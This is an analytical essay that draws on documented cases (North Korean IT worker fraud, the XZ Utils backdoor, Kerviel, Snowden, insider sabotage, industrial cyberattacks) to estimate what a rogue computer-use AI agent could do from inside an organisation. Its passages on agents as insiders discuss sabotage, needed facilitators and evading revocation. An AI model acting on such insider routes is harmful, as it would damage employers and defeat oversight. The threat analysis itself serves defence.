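The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*, published on 13 October 2026, lists the services that the workers now pay Americans to provide. These facilitators appear on camera, attend interviews and meetings, and verify false identities. They submit fingerprints and urine samples, ship packages, and keep employers' devices online in their homes. Some rent out their social media or professional networking accounts, which are valuable because they contain years of genuine activity.

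The workers find many of these people through fake ads for freelance work, such as hosting a laptop or sitting an interview for someone else. The workers claim to be, for example, Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Some teams have discussed where to look online for Americans who are short of money and will do what they are told without asking questions.

Some North Koreans also get hired and then pay a freelancer a fraction of the salary to do the work. These freelancers are usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country. Others pay freelancers to fill in applications or attend interviews. In the extreme case, one person supplies the name, another the face, a third the address and a fourth the code, and the North Korean mainly manages them.

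According to the FBI, the workers are hiring more help, partly to evade improved detection and police action. The checks have therefore had an effect, since the workers must now pay for help with things they used to avoid doing. But hired helpers can take the applicant's place in checks that require a human body. The workers now also spread their laptop farms across more homes, with fewer machines in each, so that losing one home does less damage.

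The seizures fit this. In October 2024, investigators in the Wang case took more than 70 laptops and remote access devices from eight locations, an average of about nine per location. In September 2026, agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices, an average of fewer than five per home (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

### The prosecutions

American prosecutors have charged dozens of people over the scheme. These are among the best-documented cases:

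| Defendants | Employers | Identities | Revenue | Helpers' pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | over 300 | 68 | over $17 million | not given | over 8 years in prison |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang | over 100 | at least 80 | over $5 million | nearly $700,000 | 9 years; 7 years 8 months |
| Travis and two others | not given | 3, their own | $1.28 million | at least $59,347 | guilty pleas |
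| Erick Prince | over 64 | not given | over $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | at least 4 | 1 | over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | up to 871 | hundreds of thousands | not given | 5 years |
| Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena Carrillo and others | over 70 | over 25 | about $3 million | not given | charged October 2026 |

Knoot and Prince ran separate schemes, which prosecutors announced together as affecting almost 70 companies and generating more than $1.2 million.

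The helpers received a small share of the wages that passed through their schemes. Travis and his two co-defendants received about 5%, Knoot 6% and Prince 9%, while the six American facilitators in the Wang case shared at most 14%. The helpers also took most of the risk. When the Wangs went to prison, the eight other people indicted with them were still at large.

Revenue averaged about $57,000 per employer in Chapman's case, $50,000 in the Wangs' and less than $15,000 in Prince's. These schemes ran for years and an American programmer often earns over $100,000 a year, so many of the jobs must have been brief or part-time, and it was evidently easier to get hired than to stay.

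The employers received some work for the wages they paid, so the wages were not entirely a loss. But Knoot's four employers paid more than $250,000 in wages and then spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems.

The newest case in the table shows how several people can divide the acts. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Bostelle of lending his name and a fraudulent driving licence to help a remote worker get a job, and Pena of hosting laptops at his home. A third American, whom they have not charged, allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. CrowdStrike, which helped the investigators, expects the raids on laptop farms to have a limited, mostly local effect.

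### How much does one worker earn for the state?

When the US Treasury imposed sanctions in March 2026, it gave the highest official estimate of the scheme's revenue. *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts it at nearly $800 million in 2024, at the top of the monitoring team's range of $350 million to $800 million for that year.

Estimates of the workforce vary even more. The monitoring team counts 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 inside North Korea, or 1,450 to 3,200 altogether, and calls its count conservative. In 2023 a United Nations panel put the number abroad at anywhere from 3,000 to 10,000. Dividing the money by the workers gives these yearly yields:

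| Number of workers | If revenue was $350 million | If revenue was $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,450 | $241,000 | $552,000 |
| 3,000 | $117,000 | $267,000 |
| 3,200 | $109,000 | $250,000 |
| 10,000 | $35,000 | $80,000 |

The highest result is almost 16 times the lowest. Some press reports would widen the range. Tom's Hardware described 100,000 IT workers earning $500 million a year, which is $5,000 each, or half of one month's quota. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* shows that the 100,000 figure covers all North Korean labour abroad, including garment and construction workers.

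Evidence about individual workers narrows the range. The monitoring team gives an average of $10,000 a month for workers abroad, or $120,000 a year. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), a commentary on the team's findings, cites typical earnings of $3,500 to $10,000 a month. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that six workers whom the Treasury sanctioned in October 2026 had earned at least $750,000 between them since 2025. If they started in January 2025, that is about $68,000 each per year. The highest earners make far more, and the American government has cited individuals who made $300,000.

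About $100,000 a year therefore seems a reasonable guess for an ordinary worker, though the actual figure could easily be half or double that. This guess is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's total of $800 million. Even at $120,000 each, it would take nearly 6,700 workers to earn that much, more than twice the monitoring team's highest count. Either there are more workers than the team could confirm, or they earn more, or the Treasury's total includes other income.

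The FBI estimates that the government takes 85% to 90% of the workers' revenue, so someone who brings in $100,000 would keep $10,000 to $15,000 at most. The state makes much less from the scheme than from its largest thefts. The Bybit theft was worth roughly two to four years of the whole workforce's earnings. But the wages are steadier because hundreds of separate employers pay them.

### What else they did with the access

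A job also brings authority over an employer's systems, and some workers used it for more than their work. Taking data is almost routine. According to the FBI notice, most of them have to record their screens so that their superiors can see what they do all day, and the recordings capture whatever the employer shows them. Other thefts were more deliberate. In early 2024 one of the Wangs' overseas partners got into a laptop and files belonging to a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and took technical data that American law restricts from export.

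Mandiant, a security company that supplied information to the monitoring team, found that extortion had increased since late October 2024. Recently fired workers threatened to publish their former employers' data or give it to a competitor. Previously, they had reacted more calmly to being fired and would recommend another of their own personas as a replacement. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) warned companies about the change. According to Greig's report on the Texas raids, the FBI had found by late 2026 that workers also paid people in the United States to show up at companies and laptop hosts' homes to intimidate them.

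Some of the workers stole cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware reported that four of them are wanted in the United States over thefts of more than $900,000. In March 2024, a developer at Munchables, an online game in which players deposit cryptocurrency, took about $62.5 million after preparing the code in advance. Investigators believe the developer was a North Korean IT worker.

He then had trouble moving it. He had more than 17,000 ether on a small network called Blast, and the fast services for transferring it elsewhere accepted no more than three ether at a time. Blast's own withdrawal process had no such limit but made users wait 14 days. He cashed out $6,220, about 0.01% of the total. The next day, after talks with Blast's founder, the thieves returned the money.

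The developer had enough access to take the money, but he evidently wasn't skilled at laundering it. Someone employed under a false identity, with the same access and a partner more experienced in laundering, might have kept most of it. Employees using their real identities can abuse such access too, and they don't need anyone to host their laptops.

### Where employers can stop them

The FBI recommends what it calls "identity in depth," layers of verification and access control throughout employment, because it doesn't think any single check will identify these workers. One odd sign, such as remote-control software on a work laptop or frequent changes of address and bank account, may be innocent, but several together justify a closer look. Requiring a passport, checking documents against the government's records and verifying identity live all make fraud harder. The FBI also wants personnel,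 security and IT departments to compare what they know, since each sees only some of the evidence.

Each check on its own is fairly easy to get past by paying someone. Together, the checks are harder to beat if they require the same person every time. A stranger will sit one interview for a fee, but hiring one who must also pass fingerprint checks, collect the laptop and attend a monthly office meeting costs more and creates more chances of exposure. After a worker tried to infiltrate one cybersecurity company in 2024, the company introduced fingerprint checks and began sending laptops only by deliveries that required photo identification, according to CSIS.

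The FBI warns that strict checks carry an unusually high risk of flagging legitimate employees, and that filtering applicants by suspicious names can shut out qualified people and victims of identity theft. An employer who wants remote staff will therefore probably let some impostors through. Nobody knows how many, because companies that discover one have good reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment, lost customers and legal trouble.

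### XZ Utils: a position of trust without a passport

Volunteers who run a software project ask for much less from a newcomer than an employer does. XZ Utils is a free set of file compression programs included in nearly every version of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. A Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone and without pay for more than a decade. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody he had never met took over much of that work and then hid a backdoor in the code.

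The project's public mailing list and change history show most of the steps. In October 2021 a person using the name Jia Tan began sending in small, harmless improvements. In spring 2022 other accounts began to complain that Collin was slow and to press him to bring in another maintainer, or person in charge of the project. These accounts had almost no history elsewhere, and many people now suspect that whoever was behind Jia Tan also ran them. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

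By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 he published his first official release. A February 2024 release contained the malicious code, which would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. Test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux, soon included it, but it had not yet reached the stable versions that most servers run.

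Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. He was measuring the speed of a database program and needed his test machine to be otherwise idle, but remote logins were using a surprising amount of processing power. A login that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took about 0.8. He also remembered some odd error messages from tests a few weeks earlier. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first malicious release. The Linux projects quickly withdrew the affected versions.

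As far as anyone knows, Jia Tan gained no money and damaged nothing. However, his position let him put code into software that would have reached a large share of the world's servers. The takeover took more than two years of useful work, but no known step required him to show his face, give a fingerprint, have a bank account or find a helper in the right country. Collin judged him by his contributions, as volunteer projects generally do, and an AI agent that writes good code could pass the same test.

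Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a team. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (November 2026) warned that other hackers, posing as trusted contacts on fake video calls, were also targeting the maintainers of free software. Nobody can say how often a patient stranger has succeeded, because others may have gone unnoticed. Freund noticed Jia Tan's secret entrance only because it slowed his logins by half a second.

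## What can an insider do from a desk?

The hackers who robbed Bangladesh Bank needed about sixteen months of research, deceptive emails and exploration before they sent their payment orders. An employee whose job was to write such orders would have needed almost none of that work. An insider already has an account, knows which systems matter, and has probably been trained to use them. His logins raise no alarm because he logs in every day. Fear of prison may deter him, and he still has to get past the limits on his account and the colleagues who check his work.

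A company that deploys a computer-use agent puts it in much the same position as an insider, with accounts, a task, and often more authority than the task requires. Insiders are therefore the closest human parallel to such an agent. The North Koreans who used false names also became insiders once an employer hired them. But most insiders work in a building where they can pocket a memory card or talk to a colleague over lunch, so it matters which of their acts they could have done through a screen.

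### Kerviel's €50 billion bet

Jérôme Kerviel was a junior trader at Société Générale, one of France's largest banks. His job was to earn small profits from price differences between similar investments, buying one and selling another so that he had little to lose if the market moved. By January 2008 he had instead bet about €50 billion of the bank's money, more than the total value of the bank's own shares, on a rise in European share prices.

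He hid the bets by recording fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. He had worked in the department that processes and checks traders' deals, so he knew what his colleagues would look at. His unauthorised trading dated back to 2005, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, an account of the bank's internal investigation. His immediate supervisor had no trading experience, and neither the supervisor nor the supervisor's boss properly reviewed the figures.

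Société Générale's controls produced many warnings about Jérôme Kerviel's trades, but an inquiry found 75 occasions on which the bank failed to respond adequately, the Mail & Guardian reported. The bank's own inspectors concluded that the staff who ran the checks rarely broke the rules, but did not systematically look further than the rules required. Staff could satisfy the procedure by querying a trade and getting a plausible answer. The checks did not expose the fraud until 18 January 2008, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*.

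The bank sold Kerviel's positions over three days from 21 January, while share prices were falling sharply. It lost about €6.4 billion on them, and a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion from the previous year reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion. Kerviel blames part of the loss on panic selling, but the bank could hardly have kept the positions, since a further 10% fall would have cost it another €5 billion.

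In dollars, the loss was about five times the Bybit theft, but Kerviel stole none of it. According to International Business Times, he got a bonus of €60,000 for 2006, then asked for €600,000 for 2007 and received half. He kept very little because he was trying to look like a brilliant trader, and the lost money went to the other side of his trades. Unlike a thief, an insider who only loses his employer's money doesn't need a mule or launderer, because he has no stolen money to put anywhere.

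A French court sent Kerviel to prison for breach of trust, forgery and unauthorised use of the bank's computers. It also ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion, but France's highest court of appeal cancelled that order because of the bank's own failings. He has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing. They denied it, but a report described by Mediapart cited the constant alerts of 2007 as a reason to doubt their denial. The bank's auditors said only that weak supervision had made the fraud easier or delayed its detection, according to Deutsche Welle's *Report Slams French Bank's Management on Biggest-Ever Fraud* (2008). If Kerviel is right, his managers overlooked what he was doing while he was making money, which makes his case weaker evidence of how much one person can hide.

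### What Snowden carried out of the building

Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government. He had been a systems administrator. Systems administrators keep an organisation's computers running and can often read far more than their work requires. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said he had taken more than 1.5 million documents. Snowden has disputed official figures of this size, and journalists published only a small fraction of the material.

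Few remote intruders have had as much effect on law and diplomacy as Edward Snowden. The first story based on his leaks, in June 2013, revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not permit this, and Congress ended the bulk collection. In October 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that thousands of companies used to transfer personal data to the United States, partly because of his revelations about American surveillance. Brazil's president postponed a state visit to Washington, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called Barack Obama to complain about reports that the NSA had monitored her phone.

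Snowden did part of this away from his desk. The NSA keeps its internal network separate from the Internet, and in his memoir he describes copying files onto tiny memory cards and carrying them past the guards. He then flew to Hong Kong and handed the documents to journalists. Meeting him helped convince them that he was genuine, but he might have been able to send the documents by encrypted email, as he had already done with a small sample. Someone still had to carry the files out of the building, and an AI agent on the same isolated network would have needed a facilitator for that.

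American prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia since 2013 and became a Russian citizen in 2022.

### Ninety-six databases in an hour

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked as engineers at Opexus, a Washington company that provides software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores records for many of them. Both had been to prison for hacking offences, including one against the State Department. Opexus had checked the previous seven years of their backgrounds and missed the convictions, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation then ran its own check on Sohaib, found his convictions and warned the company.

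Opexus fired the brothers in a video meeting on 18 February 2025. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the times of what followed. Opexus disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and he failed to log in five minutes later, but Opexus had not disabled Muneeb's. Between 4:56 and 5:52, Muneeb deleted about 96 databases of government information, an average of one every 35 seconds. When the brothers did not know a command, they asked an AI tool. At 4:59 Muneeb asked it how to clear the server's logs.

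The deletions shut down two systems that agencies use to manage investigations and public records requests, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg investigation. Some data was permanently lost. Agencies told people that requests they had filed during a four-day window were gone, and the outage affected a month of requests at the Export-Import Bank. Mandiant, which investigated the breach, had counted only a little over 30 deleted databases. Opexus says it helped its customers restore data, and the Senate HELP Committee described the agencies' loss of access as temporary. The damage would have been much worse without other copies of the data.

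The indictment also alleges that Muneeb copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network. Long after Opexus cut off his access, he was still using them to enter strangers' email accounts, and he booked a flight with somebody else's air miles. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The court has scheduled sentencing for 16 December.

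Opexus disabled one brother's account in time but overlooked the other's. At Eaton, an American manufacturer of power equipment, disabling Davis Lu's account itself caused damage. Lu had been a software developer there for more than a decade when a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his duties and access. He began to sabotage the company's systems with code that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profiles. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account.

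Lu's kill switch went off on 9 September 2019, when Eaton put him on leave and asked for his laptop. It affected thousands of users worldwide and cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. Investigators could easily trace the crashes because they came from a computer running under Lu's own user ID (Belanger, 2025, *Developer gets 4 years for activating network "kill switch"*). In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

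Neither attack is publicly known to have had physical consequences, and the employers repaired most of what the insiders had broken. But each attack was largely the work of one person with ordinary technical skills, and neither needed a facilitator. Revoking access is the obvious defence against a rogue employee or agent, but it has to cover every account, take effect before the insider hears of it, and allow for anything he has left running.

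### The sewage spills at Maroochy

Vitek Boden caused physical harm with a computer, but he had to drive around to do it. He had worked for the contractor that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for Maroochy Shire, a local council in Queensland, Australia. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down. Between February and April 2000 he sent false commands to the pumping stations on at least 46 occasions. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel, killing marine life and causing a terrible smell.

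He was a former insider at most, since he had never worked for the council and had no permission to use its system. But he knew the equipment as an insider would, and he had a laptop and a radio that could communicate with it. The council's staff spent weeks looking for technical faults before they concluded that somebody was interfering. Police stopped his car one night in April and found the laptop and radio inside. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

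Boden had to drive within radio range of the sewage pumping stations because the council's network used short-range radio, so his case doesn't show that someone could have done the same from another country. But his commands were electronic, and he could have sent them from home if the controls had been reachable over the Internet.

### Two hundred dollars a photograph

In 2024 and 2025, thieves targeted customers of Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. Coinbase (2025) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the thieves had paid several support workers outside the United States to collect customer data from its internal systems. The workers could see names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances because they needed these details to help customers, but they had no access to customers' money.

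The thieves used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. A caller who knows your balance and recent transactions sounds much more like your exchange. So an insider's account that couldn't move money was still very useful to people skilled at social engineering.

*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs, the outsourcing firm that employed the workers in Indore, India. The lawsuit alleges that the thieves paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. One employee sometimes took 200 photographs in a day, which would come to $40,000. The complaint describes a conspiracy that reached team leaders and managers. TaskUs disputes this and says it found only two employees who stole data, although it dismissed 226 people at the site.

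The breach affected more than 69,000 customers. Even if the thieves had bought a separate photograph of each account at the alleged price, they would have paid about $14 million. Coinbase paid $311.2 million in 2025 to reimburse customers and cover direct legal costs, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). The thieves also demanded $20 million to keep the data private. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information about them. In December 2025 its chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, as Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported.

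Coinbase had caught some of the workers long before the thieves demanded a ransom in May 2025. Its monitoring flagged staff who looked at accounts without a business reason, and the company dismissed them. But it treated these as separate incidents and realised they belonged to one campaign only after the ransom demand arrived.

### How insiders get caught

The CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University has studied insider cases since the early 2000s and has the best-known collection of them. In 2005 the centre and the US Secret Service published a study of 49 cases of computer sabotage. About nine in ten of the saboteurs had received administrator or similarly privileged access when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked. Many were former employees who got back in, often through accounts or passwords their employers had not disabled. Most victims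 noticed the sabotage only when a system failed or behaved strangely. System logs then usually helped to identify the culprit.

Fraud takes much longer to come to light than sabotage, which causes an outage that people notice within hours. A thief or a rogue trader keeps everything running and may go undetected for years. In 2012 the centre published a study of 80 fraud cases in American finance, 67 of them by insiders, in which the fraud went undetected for an average of 32 months. Audits were the most common means of detection, and specialised software seldom found anything. Kerviel went undetected for about as long, though his fraud was much larger.

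The studies are old, and the software that watches employees has improved since then, as Coinbase's monitoring suggests. A more basic problem is that nearly every insider in the studies was caught, so they can't be used to estimate how often insiders are caught. Their average detection times are probably too low as well, because they leave out frauds that are still running.

Insiders are at least easy to identify once someone looks, because the employer knows who holds each account. In a typical case from 2012, several of Toyota's servers stopped working a few hours after a contractor lost his job, and investigators traced the attack to his company laptop and user account, according to the appeals court opinion in *United States v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* (Boggs, 2015). The risk of being identified must deter many employees. Investigators can use logs to identify an AI agent's account just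 as quickly, but the person responsible for that account may not have known what the agent was doing, and the agent has no career or freedom to lose.

### Destroying is easier than directing

These insiders could destroy records, reveal secrets, sell data or lose money, but they had very little power to direct their organisations. Muneeb Akhter could delete an agency's database but not order the agency to close an investigation. Snowden embarrassed several governments, but editors, judges and legislators decided what came of it. Sohaib Akhter tried something closer to persuasion when, on the day Opexus fired him, he emailed dozens of federal employees to warn that the company employed other people without security clearance. The FBI looked into his claims, but the email did not get him his job back.

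An insider with a valid account can delete a database in a few seconds without anyone else's agreement. To direct an organisation, an insider needs other people to keep following instructions, usually for months, and any of them may ask where the instructions came from. Kerviel came closest, because he decided where €50 billion of his bank's money went. He could do so only while his superiors didn't know or, by his account, chose not to ask. Once they objected, they reversed his decision in three days.

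This may partly reflect who ends up in court. Most of these people were junior or mid-level staff, and their offences left something an investigator could count. An employee could also do harm by skewing his forecasts, recommending a friend's company or quietly delaying a project he disliked. If he did this for years, colleagues might put it down to poor judgement, and prosecutors would have no deleted files or missing money to start from.

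## Can a remote operator stop or damage physical equipment?

Many industrial control systems now connect to the Internet through an office network, so someone might do from another continent what Vitek Boden did from his car at Maroochy.

A few people have. Far more often, remote attackers stop a factory without touching its machines at all.

### Fifty-seven attacks in a year

The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 cyberattacks that had physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. ("OT" stands for operational technology, meaning industrial control systems and the equipment they run.) The report counts only deliberate, publicly known attacks that delayed production, damaged equipment or the environment, or hurt someone. It covers manufacturers, transport companies and other operators of heavy industry or infrastructure, but not hospitals, shops or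 telephone networks. Data theft alone doesn't count, but an attack that reached only office computers does if physical work stopped as a result.

Dale Peterson, a consultant on the security of industrial systems, calls this his favourite report of its kind, partly because readers can check every case. He thinks the number of such attacks is still very small and has hardly changed since 2022. He dislikes the report's other headline, that attacks by states and hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) doubled. The combined total rose from 7 to 14, but state attacks fell from 6 to 3 while hacktivist attacks rose from 1 to 11. He thinks percentages of such small numbers are useless. By his count, ransomware cases fell from 45 to 23, which accounts for most of the overall decline.

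Andrew Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells the kind of hardware the report recommends for keeping attacks out of control networks. A rise in breaches would have suited the company better, so the reported fall is fairly credible. The forecast in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025* that breaches will rise again deserves more suspicion. Ginter argues that police action won't eliminate ransomware and that the gangs have reorganised after a bad year. The data also contains errors. For example, one entry puts a single company's direct losses at $900 billion, while the main text gives about $1 billion.

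Nobody knows how many attacks the list misses. Ginter and colleagues doubt that it misses a huge number, since a stopped factory is hard to hide. They cite a survey in which about 10 of 330 respondents had a security incident that stopped or degraded an engineering system in the past year. That is 3%, and the world has hundreds of thousands of factories, so if anything the survey suggests that the list misses most cases. However, the survey includes accidents and minor faults, and people who have had an incident may be more likely to respond. Nobuo Miwa, who runs a Japanese security company, thinks the public hears of "only a tiny fraction" of attacks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cyberattacks hit global companies from factory floors to IPO* (2026), but his remark covers attacks of every kind, and he sells protection against them.

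Two of the 57 cases needed a transmitter near the target, which someone with only a keyboard and screen doesn't have. In one, false satellite positioning signals caused the container ship *MSC Antonia* to run aground in the Red Sea. In the other, pranksters in Silicon Valley changed the recorded voice on pedestrian crossing buttons, probably over a short-range Bluetooth connection. One of the remaining 55 cases, an American operation that stopped Iran from firing missiles at American aircraft, may also have needed people nearby, but too little about it is public to tell.

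Only three of the 55 entries describe someone operating a plant's controls: at a dam in Norway, a small hydroelectric plant at Tczew in Poland, and a Canadian water utility. No entry records an injury or broken machinery. Most of the rest describe late deliveries and idle factories, though an idle factory can still be serious. Fasana, a German napkin maker with 240 employees, declared bankruptcy after ransomware shut its factory for three weeks.

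### Four ways to stop a factory

An intruder who gains access to a machine's controls can stop it directly. At Tczew in August 2025, hacktivists took over an operator's screen and changed settings, and the turbine and generator stopped.

An attack can also stop machines indirectly, when the owner shuts them down as a precaution. On 6 December 2026 LG Energy Solution, a South Korean maker of electric car batteries, detected an attack and shut down its networks, which halted production worldwide. *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company later found the malicious software had not been activated and saw no evidence that anyone had gained control of its factories. By the next day, seven of its 15 plants were running again.

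Other stoppages happen because physical work depends on office computers. In December 2025, a ransomware attack hit Venezuela's state oil company, and the antivirus software it used to fix the problem disrupted its administrative system. The company then stopped loading tankers at more than ten ports. A few days later, the ports began recording deliveries by hand so that exports could continue.

A plant may also stop because an attack hit one of its suppliers or customers. In 2022 Toyota stopped all 14 of its Japanese plants for a day, though none of them had been attacked, because an attack had hit Kojima Industries, which makes plastic parts for its cars.

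Ginter and colleagues estimate that the first three causes have historically accounted for roughly 30% of stoppages each, and the last for about 10%. By that estimate, about 70% of stoppages happened without anyone reaching the machinery's controls. Intruders worked the controls in only some of the remaining 30%, which also includes attacks that disabled a control computer. The researchers could not update the split for 2025 because about two-thirds of the public accounts don't explain why the work stopped.

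### Jaguar Land Rover

The most expensive attack on the 2025 list was on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker. According to the list, the intruders used credentials they had obtained through social engineering to compromise the company's office network. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose group of hackers.

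JLR announced the attack on 2 September 2025, and its first response was to shut down all its systems worldwide. Without the software that ordered parts, it could not build cars. It began a phased restart on 8 October, five weeks later (JLR, 2025), and production returned to normal only in mid-November. Its British plants normally make around 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*), so they built at least 25,000 fewer than usual in those five weeks.

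The attackers left JLR afraid or unable to run its factories, but there is no public sign that they damaged any machines. JLR's chief executive later referred to "the production shutdown we initiated," and the company used the idle time for development and testing work on its electric cars.

The company's results show how much the shutdown hurt, though other things went wrong at the same time:

| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Profit or loss | A year earlier | Costs of the attack |
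|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | £4.9 billion | down 24% | loss of £485 million | profit of £398 million | £196 million |
| October to December 2025 | £4.5 billion | down 39% | loss of £310 million | profit of £523 million | £64 million |

The profits and losses are before tax and exclude the costs in the last column. Those costs total £260 million and are the only damage that JLR attributes entirely to the attack. Its profits over the two quarters were also about £1.7 billion lower than a year earlier. JLR (2026) blamed this partly on American tariffs, a weaker Chinese market and its own decision to wind down old Jaguar models. For the full financial year, JLR (2026) reported a profit of £14 million, down from £2.5 billion the year before. The attack must account for a good part of the difference, but the accounts don't show how much.

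Suppliers also suffered, because JLR had stopped buying parts. JLR arranged £500 million of financing to get cash to them sooner and secured £3.5 billion in emergency credit for itself, including a £1.5 billion loan with a government guarantee. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, estimated in October that the attack had cost the UK economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Its range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025). The estimate includes lost business at JLR and its suppliers and the cost of rebuilding computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The centre used a model to produce the estimate and published it before JLR had returned to normal production.

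Even so, the estimated damage from this one attack is about three times the $820 million in ransoms that Chainalysis counted worldwide for 2025, so a ransomware gang can cause losses far larger than any ransom it can collect.

### NotPetya and Stryker

An earlier attack did even more damage. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released a program called NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their data by paying, so the attackers don't seem to have wanted money. It spread by itself far beyond Ukraine, even to companies in Russia. Maersk, the Danish shipping line, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and several of its port terminals could not move containers normally. Merck, an American drug company, lost production and borrowed doses of its Gardasil vaccine from a US government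 stockpile.

The 2026 threat report puts NotPetya's cost at $1.4 billion and names its victim as "Maerk Pharmaceutical," apparently confusing Merck with Maersk. The $1.4 billion is only Merck's insurance claim. American officials put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, roughly four times the British estimate for JLR.

Stryker, an American maker of surgical equipment and implants, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. On 11 March 2026 an attack wiped data from its Microsoft-based office systems and disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping around the world. Handala, a pro-Iranian group, claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems and closed offices in 79 countries. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed an Iranian connection on the first day.

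MassDevice reported that most manufacturing was running again by late March, and Stryker told regulators on 9 April that its factories were fully operational. MedTech Dive reported that the company expected a material effect on its first-quarter results but none on its full-year guidance. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) acknowledged that some patients had to wait longer for operations because their personalised implants arrived late.

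More companies have had to stop work since then. In August an attack disrupted manufacturing and shipping at Boston Scientific, another maker of medical devices. The company had no date for recovery when Zipp (2026) reported the attack in *Boston Scientific says cyberattack has disrupted product manufacturing*. Another attack disrupted five South African container terminals on the same December weekend as the attack on LG Energy Solution. According to BNN Bloomberg, the operator expected all five to be fully working by the end of Monday. Nobody has yet published a comparable count for 2026, so these cases don't show whether such attacks became more common that year.

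### Attacks aimed at the machines

Sometimes the physical effect is the purpose. These are the best-known cases:

| Target | Physical effect | Duration | Preparation | Help on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | about 225,000 customers lost power | 1 to 6 hours | at least six months | none known |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | part of Kyiv lost power | about an hour | months, plus custom software | none known |
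| Natanz, Iran (Stuxnet), about 2009–2010 | perhaps 1,000 centrifuges broken | months | years | reportedly yes |
| Iranian steelworks, June 2022 | molten steel spilled, fire | disputed | not public | not known |
| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | extra water released | 4 hours | apparently little | none known |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | control devices disabled, power stayed on | not public | months | none known |

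The 2015 attack on Ukrainian electricity companies looks most like something a computer-use agent might do. Staff at one company watched a cursor move across a screen by itself and open circuit breakers. The attackers had taken over the operators' computers and were using them much as the operators did. They hit three companies within about half an hour and wiped computers to slow the recovery. Technicians then drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months, but most customers had power again the same evening.

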